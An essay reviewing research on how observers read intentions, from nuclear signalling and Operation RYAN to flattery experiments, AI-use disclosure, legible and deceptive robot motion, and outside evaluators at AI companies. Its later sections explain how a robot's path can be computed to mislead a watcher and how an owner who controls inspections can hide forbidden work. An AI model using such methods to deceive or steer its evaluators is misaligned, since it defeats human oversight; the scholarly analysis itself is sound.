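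Fuhrmann's draft conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (2015) compared two kinds of evidence that governments might use to judge whether a country wants nuclear weapons. The first kind consisted of three costly signals: a public statement that the country would build a bomb, ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and heavy investment in nuclear power. The second was whether the country's leader had once taken part in a rebellion. Other governments may see a former rebel as someone who takes risks and ignores rules, and so as the sort of person who would want a bomb. The leader cannot change this past, which makes it closer to an index than to a signal.

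Fuhrmann could not observe beliefs directly, so he looked at what states did. For each year from 1945 to 2000, he paired each country able to make bomb material with its neighbours and the major powers. He then checked whether the other state in each pair started a military dispute, which could be anything from a threat to a war.

In a simple comparison, countries that had promised to build a bomb were about twice as likely to become targets, those that had ratified the treaty were about 40% less likely, and those led by former rebels were about three times as likely. After accounting for distance, power, democracy and past conflict, none of the costly signals had a statistically clear effect, but having a former rebel as leader still raised the probability of a dispute by 67%.

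The finding about signals is uncertain, because they may have no effect or a substantial one that the data are too noisy to show. Fuhrmann's estimate for the treaty is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 45% in the odds of a dispute to a rise of about 60%. For public promises to build a bomb, it runs from a fall of about a fifth to more than a doubling. His result that a rebel past made no clear difference between established rivals is also uncertain. That test had 855 observations, compared with 9,857 in the main one, and its margin of error includes a rise as large as 67%.

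Fuhrmann's measure also makes it hard to isolate perception, because a state may be sure that its neighbour wants a bomb but decide that attacking is too dangerous. Former rebels also tend to behave more aggressively in office, so their opponents may be responding to that behaviour rather than to their past, although Fuhrmann controlled for how many disputes the country had recently started.

### Public and private messages over Berlin

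Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened to end Western access to the city. They collected more than 18,000 documents: State Department cables reporting what Soviet officials said in private, translations of Soviet public statements, and White House papers. They divided these into passages of about 300 words, classified roughly 1,900 by hand by whether they expressed Soviet willingness to use force, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. To measure Soviet actions, they used 91 hostile events reported in the *New York Times*, mostly soldiers stopping or delaying Western convoys.

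They then examined week by week what preceded or accompanied a rise in the number of White House papers expressing concern about Soviet resolve. When they counted only statements by senior officials, one more hostile act raised the number of such papers in the long run by about 12% to 15% of the weekly average. One more private threat raised it by 5% to 8%, and one more public threat by 2% to 3%.

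Katagiri and Min think private threats outweighed public ones because they carried less noise, although theories of audience costs predict the opposite. The White House received thousands of public speeches, which had to address allies, voters and party members as well as the adversary, while a private message had one intended reader. In October 1961 President Kennedy gave this as a reason for his secret correspondence with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, writing that their letters could be free of the polemics of the Cold War debate.

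The evidence that actions mattered is fairly good. The evidence that private signals mattered more than public ones is weaker, because in one of the main comparisons the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its likely error. The White House papers are also a better measure of officials' attention than of their beliefs. For example, an ambassador's cable about a private threat is likely to produce a memorandum simply because someone has to answer it.

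### Where the findings conflict

Katagiri and Min found that costly acts impressed the White House more than words did, but Fuhrmann found no clear sign that costly signals impressed anyone. Whether the acts were hostile or friendly may explain part of the difference. Every act in Katagiri and Min's Berlin data was hostile, while two of Fuhrmann's three signals were meant to reassure. Yarhi-Milo's hawks were quick to notice hostile acts and slow to notice friendly ones. But Fuhrmann's third signal, the promise to build a bomb, was also hostile and had no clear effect, so hostility can't explain the whole difference.

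Kai Quek's experiments produced conflicting results. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), people played a bargaining game in which a sender could pay to show resolve. Senders used the payments much as the theory predicts, and more resolved players were more willing to pay, but receivers were no more likely to give way when they saw a payment. In his later survey, people did find a threat more credible when he told them that it had been extremely costly. The survey stated the cost plainly and asked about credibility straight away. Receivers in the game had to notice the payment, work out what it implied, and risk something on their conclusion, which is nearer to what a government does.

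The gap is a problem for senders, who know why they made a sacrifice to send a signal and may assume that the other side has followed the same reasoning.

A study of Latvia is in tension with Yarhi-Milo's conclusion that leaders pay little attention to armaments. Rostoks (2018), in *Identifying intentions*, interviewed ten senior Latvian decision-makers about Russia, and they called information about its military capabilities crucial. They also gave weight to Russia's domestic politics and its breaches of international agreements. The sample is small, and interviewees may mention more factors than they would in a memo to a colleague. Latvia's position may also explain the difference, since a small state beside a much stronger one has more reason to think about what its neighbour could do. Despite these worries, Latvia kept its defence spending low after joining NATO in 2004.

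### Lists of warning signs

Governments also make the opposite mistake of trusting an index too much. *Anticipating Surprise*, by the intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo, describes the American method of strategic warning. Analysts first list the steps a country would have to take, or would probably take, before going to war, such as calling up reservists, moving fuel forward or clearing hospital beds. Each step is an indicator, and evidence that the country is taking it is an indication. With this list, collectors know what to look for, and analysts can see when several steps are happening at once.

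A list of indications drawn up in calm times makes analysts decide what evidence would change their minds before they have a reason to explain it away, and it directs their attention to steps that an attacker can hardly avoid. But Grabo did not think that analysts could produce a warning merely by adding up facts, since somebody still has to judge what the indications mean together.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival is preparing an attack, and that each of ten signs is three times as likely to appear if it is. An analyst who sees all ten and treats them as independent raises 3 to the tenth power, gets a likelihood ratio of about 59,000, and concludes that there is a 98% chance of an attack. But if the rival is holding an exercise, that one cause could produce all ten signs, and the reports would look the same to him. Together they are then worth no more than one sign, and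 the chance of an attack is 0.3%.

### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint operation to detect the preparations, called RYAN from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published some of Moscow's orders in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991).

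Moscow ordered its officers in London to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, and to watch blood donation centres. It also wanted to know about any rise in the price paid to donors, although British donors are not paid. It suspected that church leaders and bankers might receive advance warning of an attack.

Some of these signs are linked to war, since a ministry planning an attack will probably work late. But ministries also work late on budgets, and cleaners turn on lights, so lit windows were weak evidence of an attack. The KGB had more reason to trust that they met the other half of Jervis's definition, which is that the sign isn't staged, because nobody in London was likely to be lighting windows to mislead the Soviets.

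The reporting made matters worse. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London did not believe that an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters' growing file of these reports mostly reflected how diligently officers were following instructions, and it would have grown in much the same way whether or not NATO was planning an attack.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations urgent telegrams during the exercise that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher readiness.

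Whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they had not seen a genuine danger of war, and gave weight to the possibility that they talked of war to influence Western opinion. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode and judged the estimate far too confident. Its report, made public in 2015, warned that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without knowing it.

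The historian Simon Miles disagreed in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using records from Warsaw Pact countries, he argued that the Soviet side understood Able Archer as an exercise and that RYAN was still being set up in 1983. Vojtech Mastny had raised similar doubts in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009). Gordievsky saw what Moscow sent to London, but that doesn't establish what its leaders believed, and important Soviet records remain closed. The claim that the exercise nearly caused a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence. RYAN did exist, though, and it was a poor way to find out what NATO intended, whether or not anyone in the Kremlin panicked.

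### Leaders who think their own intentions are plain

American officials in 1983 knew that Able Archer was an exercise, and it took them some effort to imagine that others might not. Jervis had described this failing as a general one in *Deterrence and Perception*, an article published the winter before. He argued that leaders know other states' intentions are hard to read but usually believe their own are clear, especially when they don't want to expand, so they seldom try to see their own acts as an adversary would.

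In one of his examples, President Theodore Roosevelt exaggerated how tense relations with Japan had become in 1907 and 1908, because he expected Britain, a friendly observer, to respond by restraining the Japanese. British officials decided instead that Roosevelt needed restraining. A senior Foreign Office official wrote that the president was playing a dangerous game, and that it was lucky he was dealing with people as cool-headed as the Japanese.

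The same confidence can weaken a threat. Many Japanese leaders in 1941 expected the United States to fight after Pearl Harbor but thought it would settle for a limited war. Hitler thought Britain would probably make peace once Poland had fallen. Jervis argues that British and American leaders were so sure of their own intentions that they assumed others understood them too. They tried to show that they would fight but made little effort to show that they would keep fighting after early defeats.

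Katagiri and Min describe a failure of this kind in October 1973, during the war that Egypt and Syria had begun. After Moscow threatened to intervene, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to show resolve. Soviet leaders were baffled, and many concluded that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Alerts are expensive, and Soviet leaders accepted that this one was real, but they attributed it to the wrong motive.

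Jervis suggested that every government should have an office to reconstruct how its rivals see the world, and that every policy paper should say how each option would look to them. He noted that Britain had tried something like this during the Second World War, with some success. Such an office would have to guess, and its guesses would be open to all the biases that Yarhi-Milo found. But it would at least prompt people to consider their rivals' views when they might otherwise not.

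Reagan wrote in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that he was surprised to learn, over his first three years in office, that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were genuinely afraid of the United States. He had always felt that American deeds must make it clear to anyone that the country used its power only for good.

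## Whether people discount behaviour that looks staged

Officials who explain away a rival's concession are doing what people do every day when they discount a favour or compliment from someone who wants something. Psychologists have studied this habit in individuals by keeping the act the same, changing the apparent motive, and measuring how much the observer's judgement changes.

The American social psychologist Harold Kelley gave the standard account in the early 1970s. His discounting principle holds that observers give any one cause less credit for an act when other plausible causes are also present. If a man gives money to a beggar when he thinks nobody is looking, an observer will probably put it down to kindness. If he does it in front of a woman he hopes to impress, the observer has another explanation and infers less kindness. Kelley also described the reverse, the augmentation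 principle, by which observers infer a trait more strongly when someone acts on it despite a sacrifice or a risk.

In an experiment that John Thibaut and Henry Riecken published in 1955, participants asked two people to do something for them, one who seemed higher in status than they were and one who seemed lower. Both agreed, because the experimenters had told them to. Participants tended to think that the higher-status person had agreed willingly and that the other had given in to pressure, and they warmed more to the higher-status person.

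This discounting follows from the likelihood ratio. In the month before promotions, employees who don't admire their manager also have a reason to compliment her, so she is right to treat each compliment as weaker evidence of admiration.

Bayes' rule also limits how much she should discount an act. A second possible motive can cancel the evidence of sincerity it provides, but the act becomes evidence of insincerity only if the insincere perform it more often than the sincere. For example, admirers might hold back before promotions because they don't want to look like flatterers, so that only 40% of them compliment her while 50% of the others do. A compliment should then lower her confidence that an employee admires her from 50% to 44%.

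### Flattery and its motive

Another American social psychologist, Edward Jones, spent much of his career studying ingratiation, the attempt to make a particular person like you in order to gain something from them. He saw that ingratiators face a dilemma. An employee has most reason to flatter his boss when he depends heavily on her good opinion, but that is also when she most expects flattery.

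In 1961 Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen played students recordings of a man being interviewed for a job. The students heard the interviewer describe the sort of person the job required, and then heard the applicant describe himself as either exactly that sort of person or nearly the opposite. Students who heard a perfect match gave cautious, middling ratings of what the man was really like. Those who heard a mismatch confidently took him at his word, since an applicant trying to make a good impression would not describe himself as wrong for the job.

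People often discount too little, however. In 1967 Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate what each writer really thought, on a scale from 10 to 70. When students believed that the writers had chosen their side, their ratings of pro-Castro and anti-Castro writers were about 42 points apart. When they believed that an instructor had assigned the side, the gap was still about 21 points, though it should have almost vanished because the assignment was enough to explain the side each writer took. A fluent essay may be slight evidence that its writer believes it, but hardly enough to justify a gap that large.

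Flattery benefits from the same weakness. The Dutch psychologist Roos Vonk found that the people whom an ingratiator praises like him more than bystanders do, and she put the difference down largely to vanity. A bystander looks for an ulterior motive, while the person who has just heard that she is brilliant already has an explanation she likes. (Leaders who come home from summits feeling that they have got on well with a rival may be open to the same error.)

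### Helping without asking the price

If you ask two friends to help you move house, one may say yes at once, while the other may first ask how many flights of stairs there are. Both may turn up and carry the same boxes, but the one who asked has shown that his help depends on how much work is involved. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested whether observers draw this conclusion and whether helpers know that they do.

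The participants played two games, one after the other. In the helping game, a participant could pay to help someone else. He did not know exactly how much this would cost, but he could find out before deciding. In the trust game, a second player decided how much money to send him. The experimenters tripled the money, and he decided how much to give back. Some participants knew that the second player would learn whether they had checked the cost as well as whether they had helped. In another version of the experiment, the information about how they had decided was the time they had spent considering the cost.

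People who helped without calculating received more trust, and they also gave more back, so observers were right to treat this kind of help as what Jervis calls an index. But participants were more likely to help this way when the second player could see how they had decided. Helping without checking the cost is convincing because it seems to involve no thought about how one comes across, yet some participants were thinking about the impression they made, like the visitors to Goffman's cottages who put on a smile well before they reached the door.

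Staging weakens the evidence even if trustworthy people are as likely to stage the behaviour as untrustworthy people. Suppose that when nobody can see, 60% of trustworthy people and 30% of untrustworthy people help without looking, so helping this way raises an observer's belief that someone is trustworthy from 50% to 67%. If an audience leads a third of the rest of each group to do the same, the shares rise to 73% and 53%, and the observer's belief rises only to 58%.

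Cheats in these games have good reason to help without checking the cost. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran their own version with 1,306 pairs of British players in each experiment. Helping cost between nothing and 10p, and a fully trusting partner could give the helper 30p. A cheat who thought that helping blind would win complete trust should have been willing to risk 10p for it. He would also have gained more from being trusted than an honest player who meant to give half the money back. Costs therefore can't explain why helping blind should distinguish honest players from cheats.

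Engeler and Raihani again found that people who didn't check the cost of helping were more trustworthy. Perhaps few players thought, as a careful cheat would, of skipping the check just to win trust. It is less clear that observers noticed the difference, since Engeler and Raihani call the evidence "mixed" on whether observers trusted people more for helping without checking. Their planned test of trustworthiness also combined players whose partners could see how they had decided with players whose partners could not, so it provides little evidence about how much an audience makes the index less reliable.

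They also ran the experiment with punishment, where a player could pay to take money from someone who had cheated a third person. Quick, unthinking punishment was not a sign of good character. Among players who declined to punish, those who hadn't checked the price proved more trustworthy than those who had. This is probably because hesitating before helping suggests selfishness, while hesitating before punishing may show concern for the person about to be hurt. Observers can use spontaneity as an index only if they correctly understand what a good person would do without thinking.

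Even when observers reward unthinking help, the reward seems modest. To plan their own study, Engeler and Raihani reviewed the supplementary results of the 2016 paper and found that the estimated effects varied considerably but were generally small or medium. They chose a sample large enough to detect an effect that explained only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If blind and calculating helpers were equally common, an effect of that size would mean that a random blind helper received more money than a random calculating one about 58 times in 100.

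In a stricter test, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated one central result from each of 26 online experiments, including the 2016 paper, which was one of two they picked at random. They collected 1,826 observations, compared with 735 in the original, to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large. They didn't find the effect, and their estimate differed from the original by more than chance would readily explain. FORRT's page on *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, part of an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed. They tested only one result, so the paper's other findings could still be right.

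Quick decisions may be a poor index for another reason. A well-known experiment had reported that people who had to decide quickly gave more to a common pool, but when many laboratories repeated it, their *Registered Replication Report* found no sign that time pressure caused people to cooperate. The higher giving among people who met the time limit seems to reflect which people managed to meet it. This is less of a problem for the observer than it may seem, because she can still learn from speed if generous people decide faster, even if haste doesn't make people generous.

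The current evidence leaves open the possibility that people try to look spontaneous for observers who hardly reward it. Quek's senders made a similar mistake when they paid for signals that receivers ignored.

### Admitting to AI use and denying it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported thirteen experiments in 2025 in which people trusted someone less after he told them he had used AI in his work. This held for individuals such as professors and analysts and for organisations such as investment funds. Listeners do not discount such an admission, because someone who wants to make a good impression has little reason to admit to something that people hold against him. They think less of him because they believe it.

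Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Suppose trust is 100 for a worker who keeps quiet, 80 for one who admits to using AI, and 60 for one who is found out. Keeping quiet then gives higher expected trust whenever the chance of exposure is below a half. Many users will say nothing, so observers learn little from silence. People who did the work alone therefore have a reason to say so, but AI users can make the same claim.

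Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured how much such a denial helps the person who makes it. They paid 143 people 20p per correct answer to count emojis in five crowded grids, such as frogs among pieces of broccoli. Nearly all of them could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. Then 491 British adults acted as judges. Each received 40p and could spend some of it to destroy part of the £1 bonus of someone who had got all five answers right. Every penny spent destroyed 5p, and the judge gained nothing. In some cases the judge knew how many times the person had used the button, and in others only how many times the person claimed to have used it.

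| Tasks done with AI | Bonus destroyed when the judge knew the true number | Bonus destroyed when the judge had only the person's word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Judges punished people who said they had used no AI slightly more than people they knew had used none. The difference was statistically clear, and Niszczota and Grützner had predicted it, reasoning that listeners would wonder whether a denial was true. But judges were easier on people who admitted to using AI for every task than on people they knew had done so, perhaps because they gave some credit for honesty.

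In Niszczota and Grützner's study, workers who said they had used no AI lost 11.5% of their bonus, against 32.3% for those who said they had used it throughout. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that workers lose either way, because people punish AI use and suspect those who deny it, but the penalty for denying it was much smaller. The judges' behaviour fits a fairly mild suspicion. If they assumed that every liar had used AI for all five tasks, and punished liars only for the AI use and not for lying, the extra punishment would imply that they thought about 7% of the denials were false. If they assumed that liars had used it only once, the figure would be nearly half.

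The experiment may also exaggerate the suspicion. Everyone in the self-report group had to state a number, and each judge saw denials mixed in with admissions, which would remind them that a denial could be a lie. Outside the laboratory, as Niszczota and Grützner point out, people who want to hide their AI use can avoid mentioning it. But little was at stake in counting emojis, and a teacher reading a student's essay may be much more suspicious.

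### Displays that everyone knows are deliberate

Some evidence suggests that people do not always discount behaviour that looks staged. *Predictable and predictive emotions* reviews experiments in which strangers who would play together only once trusted one another more than standard theory predicts, especially when they could exchange cheap talk or show emotion. Many receivers in such games trust the person making a promise, even though they know that the promise costs nothing and that the person would like their money.

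*The social brain* describes deliberate signalling, in which both sides know that signals are passing between them, as important for keeping cooperation going, and suggests that it also has a critical role in restoring trust after a breakdown. Suppose a man brings his wife flowers after a quarrel. She knows why he bought them, and he knows that she knows. Kelley's principle gives her no reason to discount the gift, because the motive she would suspect is that he wants to make up, which is what she hopes to learn. If she wondered instead whether he had stopped gambling, the flowers would give her almost no evidence.

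Whether an obvious motive makes an act less informative depends on what the observer wants to know. A job applicant who acts modestly may only want to please, so the behaviour is weaker evidence of modesty. A wish to please doesn't undermine an apology, because that wish is what an apology expresses. When an observer wants to know whether an actor is benign or hostile, the wish to please usually makes friendly behaviour less informative, since hostile actors also want to please for a while.

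### How large the discount is

The experiments on essays and on AI use show roughly how much of their usual response observers keep when they have reason to doubt the evidence. Jones and Harris's students kept about half when they knew that the writer had no choice. In the AI experiment, using AI for five tasks rather than none raised the punishment by 26 points when judges knew the truth and by 21 points when they relied on the person's word. Judges therefore responded about 80% as strongly to reports as to facts, though they may have reduced the punishment partly to reward candour.

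These figures come from artificial settings and measure different things, but in both, people discounted partially. The students should have discounted far more. Whether the AI judges were too suspicious or too trusting depends on how many of the denials were false, which can't be worked out from the punishments.

Observers don't need to discount a deliberate act if insincere people would not find it worth performing. *Cooperating to show that you care* applies this to helping. A person whose fortunes depend on yours gains more by helping you than an indifferent person does, so help that requires sacrifice can show how much he has at stake in your welfare.

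*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* describes a model in which even useless displays win trust. Patient people are more willing to give something up now to be trusted later, and they are also more likely to repay that trust. Observers can therefore learn something from a useless contribution to a common project, such as some demonstrations of loyalty, even if everyone understands why people make it. In the model, observers who are unsure of someone's loyalty may also demand the display even if he claims a good excuse.

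The discount also disappears when the observer doesn't have to rely on the actor's word. Niszczota and Grützner's judges destroyed 9.8% of the bonus of people who had no access to AI, and 9.7% of the bonus of people who could have used it but who the judges knew had not.

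## The argument that legible behaviour will be discounted

A benign actor that expects suspicion might try to make its behaviour impossible to misread. Robotics researchers have worked out how to do this in a case simple enough to calculate. A robot arm reaches for one of two bottles while a person watches, and the researchers call the movement legible if the person can quickly and correctly infer which bottle the arm is going for.

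### A reach designed for a watcher

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished legible movement from predictable movement. Someone who already knows the goal expects the robot arm to go straight there, and movement that does so is predictable. Legible movement is meant to help someone who doesn't know the goal work it out from the first part of the path.

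In their mathematical model, the watcher assumes that the robot doesn't waste effort. Partway through the movement, he considers each bottle and works out how much longer than necessary the whole trip would be if the arm were going there. The longer the detour, the less likely he thinks that goal is:

probability of a goal = *k* × prior × e^(−detour)

Here *k* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The example below measures effort by distance alone, which is simpler than the researchers' measure.

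Suppose the hand starts 5 units from each bottle, the bottles are 6 units apart, and the watcher thinks both are equally likely targets. The hand is going for the right-hand bottle. If it heads straight there, then after 1 unit it has made no detour on the way to that bottle, but it would have made a detour of 0.82 units on the way to the other. The watcher puts the chance that it is going right at 69%. If the hand instead starts by moving 1 unit sideways to the right, the detours are 0.47 units for the right-hand bottle and 1.66 for the left, and the watcher's estimate is 77%. The whole path is 9% longer than the straight one, but the watcher is surer of the goal early on.

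A path's legibility score is the average probability that the watcher gives to the true goal during the movement, with early moments counting more than late ones. High-scoring paths swing away from the wrong bottle instead of going straight to the right one, as a predictable path would. Experiments with human observers supported the model, including its prediction that a movement can be more legible by being less predictable.

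Exaggeration can also go too far. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot's path could stray from what people expect. Novice users read the goal better from exaggerated paths within the limit, but paths beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. The score doesn't capture this, because the model's watcher only compares the two bottles and doesn't consider that the robot might be broken or doing something else.

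### The same calculation in reverse

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the same model of the watcher to hide the goal. The researchers searched for the path that gave the true goal the lowest probability. With two bottles, that path makes the wrong bottle look as likely as possible. In the example, the hand would start by moving 1 unit to the left, and the watcher would then put the chance that it was going right at only 23%.

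People can make movements deceptive without any mathematics. When six volunteers drew deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, they made it lean towards the wrong goal in 67% of cases. The path the model calculated misled online viewers nearly as well as one by a professional animator, and the method also worked with a real robot arm. Some of the people the arm fooled reasoned as the model assumes, saying that its first movement would have been inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle.

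A legible reach is therefore a signal in Jervis's sense. Someone chose it to influence the watcher, its meaning depends on a tacit understanding that arms take the direct path, and nothing in it guarantees that it is true. The watcher may still take it for an index if he thinks nobody designed the movement to influence him.

Some people keep this belief even after a lean has misled them. Dragan and colleagues had twelve people play a game in which they tried to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot made a deceptive reach. Seven players thought the deception was intentional, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three gave a mechanical explanation, such as the arm needing to stretch.

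### The argument

The argument that suspicious observers will dismiss legible behaviour applies to governments and companies as well as robots. It has four steps:

1. Observers know, or suspect, that the actor designed its behaviour for them to read.
2. A hostile actor could behave in the same way, and would.
3. The behaviour is therefore almost as common among hostile actors as among benign ones, so it barely separates the types.
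4. A rational observer will therefore give it little weight.

The third and fourth steps follow from the second, because behaviour that both types show about equally often has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A deliberate act is still good evidence if hostile actors would not imitate it, so the first step of the argument matters less than it seems to. Observers who suspect that an act is deliberate are more likely to discount it, but whether they should depends on what hostile actors would do.

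### When people start to suspect

Dragan and colleagues also studied how suspicion develops in an online experiment with 51 people. Each person watched six movements of a dot towards one of two goals. They saw the first half of each movement, guessed the goal, and then saw where the dot went.

For one group the dot always leaned towards the wrong goal, which fooled everybody in the first round but worked far less well by the sixth. Once watchers notice that a robot always leans the wrong way, they can pick the other goal, so its motion is as readable as if it always leaned the right way. For a second group the dot took an ambiguous path up the middle, which fooled about 40% of people at first and about half overall.

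For the third group, the dot leaned falsely in the first round, and after that it was equally likely to lean truly or falsely. A lean that is true only half the time gives the watcher no information, so he should ignore it. Yet people in this group kept following it, and they made more wrong guesses than either of the other groups. Four of the six leans were false, but the two true ones were enough to keep people believing the rest.

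These groups were small, and Dragan and colleagues expected that over many more rounds people would come to follow the mixed leans only half the time. But the experiment suggests that people tend to trust designed behaviour too much when they first meet it. They become suspicious mainly when it has misled them repeatedly and they could check.

A setting can also make observers suspicious in advance. When the researchers asked six people to deceive an onlooker with their own arms, one reached directly for the wrong object without exaggerating, and explained that in a game an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspect a trick. Rival governments are in a setting like this most of the time, so the first step of the argument is usually true for them. A very clear display of goodwill may even make them wary.

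Deception can also damage trust in the actor more generally. The twelve players in the bottle game rated the robot as less trustworthy after its deceptive reach, and some said that it had played by the rules but they now knew it could trick them. One player's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rules.

### Whether a hostile actor would copy it

An actor has no reason to mislead an observer who wants the same thing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a game in which a sender sees how a coin has landed and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who guesses heads or tails. Both win if the guess is right. Even if they start without a shared language, they will settle on one as long as they learn whether each guess was right.

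A robot and its workmate are close to this position, because both do better if the person knows which bottle to leave alone. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that the motion improved their performance, made the work more fluent, and increased measures such as trust or comfort. It helped even though the robot's designers had planned it for people to read.

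This reply works only if the observer already believes that interests align. A worker wondering which bottle the robot will take can assume this, but a government wondering whether its neighbour is a friend can't, because that is the question it is trying to answer. The observer doesn't have to be certain, though, since a few deceivers do little harm to a signal that most people use honestly. Suppose a worker thinks that one robot in twenty is an opponent whose leans are true only half the time, and that the other robots' leans are always true. She should expect 97.5% of leans to be true.

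Faking may also take more effort than it is worth. In the bottle example, a truthful exaggeration adds 0.47 units to the path, while a false one adds 1.66 because the hand has to come back. Dragan and colleagues note that, when there are two goals, a layout that lowers the effort of honest clarity also raises the effort of deception. If being believed is worth 1 unit to the robot, only the truthful lean is worth making, but at 3 units both are. Sunk costs work in the same way when the sacrifice deters deceivers, and tied hands work by attaching a later penalty to lying.

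An act can also limit what the actor can do next. Suppose the arm pushes the left-hand bottle off the table, then reaches for the other one. Everyone can see that the push is a performance, but it is still strong evidence that the arm won't pick up the left-hand bottle, because an arm whose goal was that bottle could not copy the act without losing it.

Both kinds of protection also burden benign actors. Rosenstock, who writes about companies that develop AI, points out that some signals require little change in behaviour, while more demanding ones may be incompatible with competitive success. A well-meaning company may then stay quiet because proving its intentions would put it at too great a disadvantage. Observers will therefore often have to judge well-meaning companies without such proof, though it is no less convincing when a company does provide it.

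### Showing and letting people look

An actor that wants others to judge its intentions can choose what to show them or let them choose what to look at. Suppose a factory has 20 rooms, and a hostile owner would hide forbidden work in one of them. If the owner picks 5 rooms to show a visitor, the visitor will see 5 innocent rooms whether the owner is benign or hostile, so he learns nothing. If the visitor picks 5 rooms at random when he arrives, he has a 25% chance of finding the forbidden work if the owner is hostile. If he starts out 50% confident that the owner is benign, finding nothing raises his confidence to 57%, or to 67% if he picks 10 rooms.

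The visitor may learn more from the owner's consent than from the visit. Suppose a hostile owner gains 10 if he is trusted and loses 40 if he is found out. If the visitor can pick 5 rooms, a hostile owner who agrees has a 75% chance of gaining 10 and a 25% chance of losing 40, an average loss of 2.5. He will refuse, so an owner who agrees is probably benign. If the visitor can pick only 3 rooms, a hostile owner gains 2.5 on average and will agree as readily as anyone else.

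These benefits disappear if the owner learns the visitor's choice in time to move the work. They also shrink if the owner can throw out a visitor who gets close, or decide what the visitor may publish. The visit may then look like an inspection, but the owner controls what it reveals.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, offer a current example. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The news agency ANI reported both commitments that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. The commitments are signals in Jervis's sense, since a company with something to hide could make the same promise. The evaluators' findings may be an index, because people who work inside a company can ask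 questions that nobody has prepared for. It is also harder to keep up a pretence for months than for a two-day visit.

How much outsiders can conclude from this depends on the same things as in the factory. An evaluator who chooses which records and systems to examine and can publish unwelcome findings provides much better evidence than one who only reads what the company sends. A company could also keep its promise by giving full access to one part of its work and none to another.

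Rosenstock lists agreeing to independent audits among the ways developers can express good intentions. For any such signal, Rosenstock asks how hard it would be to send it without doing what it stands for, and how its meaning might change once people know that rewards depend on it. Rosenstock uses the word "signal" more broadly than Jervis does, to include any visible output that carries information about a company. On this view, a company can't choose which parts of its conduct other people will treat as evidence. Outsiders can look at what its press releases leave out as well as what the company chose to include.

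Inspection is also less likely than display to change what the actor values. Rosenstock mentions that thinking in terms of signals might lead people to aim for visible beneficence instead of beneficence. A company that chooses its own displays has a reason to focus on safety work that looks impressive, but if inspectors might look anywhere, it also has a reason to do the dull work.

### Believing the next move

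The people who watched the robot arm only had to work out which bottle it would take, which they could do without knowing why the robot was there. Likewise, an observer can trust legible behaviour as a sign of an actor's next move while learning little about its ultimate aims.

Suppose a state announces its troop movements a week in advance, and its neighbour can check each announcement afterwards. A benign state always tells the truth, and a hostile one does too except in the week it attacks, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given week. If the neighbour thinks the state is equally likely to be benign or hostile, it should be 99.5% sure that next week's announcement is true, even though it has no idea which type of state it faces.

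The hostile state copies the behaviour almost perfectly, so the neighbour learns very slowly which type of state it faces. After a year of true announcements, the chance that the state is hostile has fallen only from 50% to 37%. But the announcements still let the neighbour plan its own exercises, avoid accidental clashes, and send soldiers home for the harvest. The neighbour would also notice if the announcements stopped.

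Reliable weekly announcements may not be enough for safety. Each one deserved almost complete trust, but before the year began, the chance that the state would attack during the year was about 20%. More detailed announcements would do little to reduce that risk, because a hostile state could provide the detail as well. The argument for discounting is therefore much stronger for long-term aims than for next week's movements.

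### The alternative to being legible

Observers still attribute intentions to an actor that gives up on being legible. When the dot in the robot studies took its ambiguous path, many people were unsure where it was going. But Dragan and colleagues were surprised by how many were very confident that it was "clearly" moving towards one goal or the other, when it was moving straight up the middle. These people seem to have read a definite goal into a movement that gave them no evidence of one.

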